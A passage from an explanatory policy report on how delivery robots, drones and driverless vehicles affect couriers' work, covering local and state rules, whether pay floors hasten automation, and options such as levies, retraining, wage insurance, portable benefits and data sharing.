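Access rules protect couriers' work only as long as robots get in people's way. A company could meet every objection about sidewalks by building narrower robots that give way to pedestrians, and still take the same orders from couriers.

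### Drones and driverless vehicles

San Francisco's drone-testing rule mentions jobs, but not couriers' jobs. DoorDash had leased a building in the Mission District and planned to test drones outside it. The city's supervisors voted unanimously to make the company ask the Planning Commission first, Mission Local (2025) reports. The sponsor, Jackie Fielder, wanted to stop technology companies from taking over space for repair shops, warehouses and similar businesses, according to 48 Hills. DoorDash expected to employ about 200 people at the site, the Potrero View reports, so the rule could delay some jobs.

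Drone flight is a federal matter in the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration's main concern is safety. In August 2025 it proposed standard rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, so that companies would no longer need individual waivers. The rules would make it cheaper to open a drone service in a new city, but they don't address couriers' work.

Bills that require a person on board a driverless vehicle affect jobs more directly. California's legislature twice passed such a requirement for heavy trucks, with supporters citing road safety and drivers' jobs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and 2024. Another California bill, AB 33, as first written, would have barred driverless vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses without a human safety operator. Illinois was considering legislation on driverless vehicles in October 2026. In *Will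 Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, Steinke (2026) objects to the legislation's protections for manufacturers on grounds of safety, privacy and public consent.

Requiring a person on board adds less to the cost of each order when the vehicle carries more orders. An attendant paid $20 an hour adds $6.67 to a 20-minute trip with one dinner, but $2 per order in a van that delivers ten orders an hour. The requirement would nearly rule out driverless cars for single meals, though a van could still be cheaper than ten couriers.

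### Do pay floors hasten automation?

Uber argues that protections tied to fares can backfire. When a city makes human-driven trips more expensive, robotaxi companies gain more by launching there, even if other places need the service more, an effect Uber calls "regulatory arbitrage". Uber has an interest in this argument because it pays for many of these protections, but the incentive is real and applies equally to delivery.

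A pay floor brings forward the date when machines become cheaper than couriers. If a machine delivery costs $13 today and the cost falls by 20% a year, it would take about four years to fall below the $5.20 that a platform pays a courier without a pay floor. It would take about 20 months to fall below New York's $8.89 and about nine months to fall below Seattle's $11.02. The 20% is an illustration, and a slower fall in costs would widen the gaps between these dates.

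The places where companies have deployed machines so far don't fit the argument well. Alexandria Living Magazine lists Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami, Dallas–Fort Worth and Atlanta as places where Serve launched or expanded in the year before it came to Alexandria, Virginia. Proposition 22's pay guarantee covers couriers in Los Angeles, but Texas and Georgia have no pay floor for couriers, and their ordinary minimum wage is the federal $7.25 an hour. DoorDash chose the suburbs of Phoenix for its Dot robot. Neither Seattle nor New York, which have the best-known pay floors, is among these places.

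Weather, streets and permits explain more of the pattern. Most of the cities are warm, and Phoenix's suburbs have wide roads and houses with driveways. Couriers are expensive in New York, but DoorDash doesn't yet have a machine that works well in such a crowded city. Uber says robotaxi companies tend to start in well-off areas with strong demand and predictable traffic, partly for technical reasons.

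High pay can't attract delivery machines that a city doesn't allow. San Francisco offers the clearest comparison, because its robotaxis and delivery robots face the same high labor costs. California, rather than the city, decides where robotaxis may operate, and they had an estimated 15% of ride-hailing spending there. The city controls sidewalk robots and allows nine. DoorDash took Dot to Fremont, across the bay, where officials had agreed to it.

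Uber could still be right about the future. As long as robots cost more than couriers almost everywhere, companies choose places where they can learn, and local labor costs matter little to that choice. Those costs should matter more as machines become cheaper. Researchers could test this by comparing launch dates and fleet sizes across many cities, controlling for weather, density and permits, and by checking whether platforms move machines into a city after it raises courier pay.

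Couriers may prefer pay floors even if the floors speed up automation. In New York, couriers who kept their access to work earned much more per hour, which might be worth facing competition from machines a few years earlier. Seattle's regular couriers saw no lasting rise in monthly earnings, so an earlier switch to machines would hurt them with little gain to offset it.

A city could also remove the incentive to use machines without cutting couriers' pay. Funding couriers' benefits with a $1 charge on every courier delivery gives machines a $1 cost advantage, which the city could avoid by charging 50 cents or a dollar on all deliveries, whether by courier or machine. Offsetting Seattle's whole pay floor would take a charge of about $5.80 on each machine delivery, and customers would probably pay some of it.

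### Paying for the transition

**A levy on machine deliveries** would slow automation a little and raise money from the companies that gain from it. In the main break-even example, machines carried 211 orders and couriers' total pay fell by about $1,420. A levy that replaced all of that pay would have to be about $6.70 per machine delivery, more than the $4 each one saves, so the platform would stop using machines. But if couriers could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, instead of $15, during the 94 hours they no longer spend online, they would lose only $282, which a levy of $1.34 per machine delivery would cover.

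The best levy therefore depends on what other work couriers can find, which nobody has measured. A flat charge would also penalize using machines for orders that no courier wanted. Yglesias reports that DoorDash charges customers the same delivery fee for Dot as for a courier, so for now a small levy would probably come out of the company's savings rather than a customer's discount. New York has long funded injury insurance for black-car drivers with a surcharge on fares, so collecting a small sum per trip is at least practical.

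**Retraining** suits full-time riders better than people who deliver for four hours a week. JD.com's plan is the largest example, but there will probably be far fewer repair jobs than couriers. Evidence from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for people who lost jobs to imports, is mixed. The research firm Mathematica found in 2012 that participants earned less than similar workers after four years. The economist Benjamin Hyman found in 2018 that they gained substantially at first, but that the gains faded.

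**Income support** reaches people who can't retrain. The same American program offered wage insurance, which paid workers over 50 who took lower-paid jobs up to half the difference in wages. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that it helped people return to work sooner and earn more. Couriers are harder to insure, since it can be unclear whether their earnings fell because machines took their orders or because they chose to work less. A fund could avoid this problem by paying regular couriers when orders per hour logged in fall across a neighborhood, regardless of what each courier earned. During the pandemic, the United States extended unemployment payments to self-employed workers, but officials struggled to verify past earnings and prevent fraud.

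**Portable benefits** belong to the worker and combine contributions from several apps. In a Pennsylvania pilot that began in 2024, DoorDash paid 4% of eligible couriers' earnings before tips into savings accounts. On a typical $5.20 payment, that is 21 cents. Couriers can keep the money when they change platforms, and the company doesn't have to make them employees. But because contributions depend on earnings, they shrink when machines take orders away, so these accounts would help couriers who keep their work more than those who lose it.

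A city could, at little cost, make **advance notice** a condition of a robot permit. American employers with at least 100 employees usually have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but self-employed couriers get none when they stop receiving offers. Platforms might object that notice reveals their plans to competitors. Notice doesn't create other work, but it would give couriers time to look for some, and researchers time to record orders and earnings before the machines arrive.

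**Data sharing** is the proposal with the most precedent. San Francisco requires monthly data from robot tests. Boston requires delivery companies to have a permit and to report each order with its own identification number (City of Boston, 2026). New York's monthly records showed that couriers' waiting time had fallen while their trips held steady. Uber also calls for transparent data on how driverless vehicles affect drivers.

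Companies have reasonable concerns about trade secrets and customers' privacy, but weekly totals for each neighborhood would pose little risk to either. In Chicago, the robots can stay beyond May 2027 only if the city council votes to allow it. The council could use that vote to require Coco and Serve to report their deliveries, and the platforms to report couriers' orders, hours and pay in the same neighborhoods.
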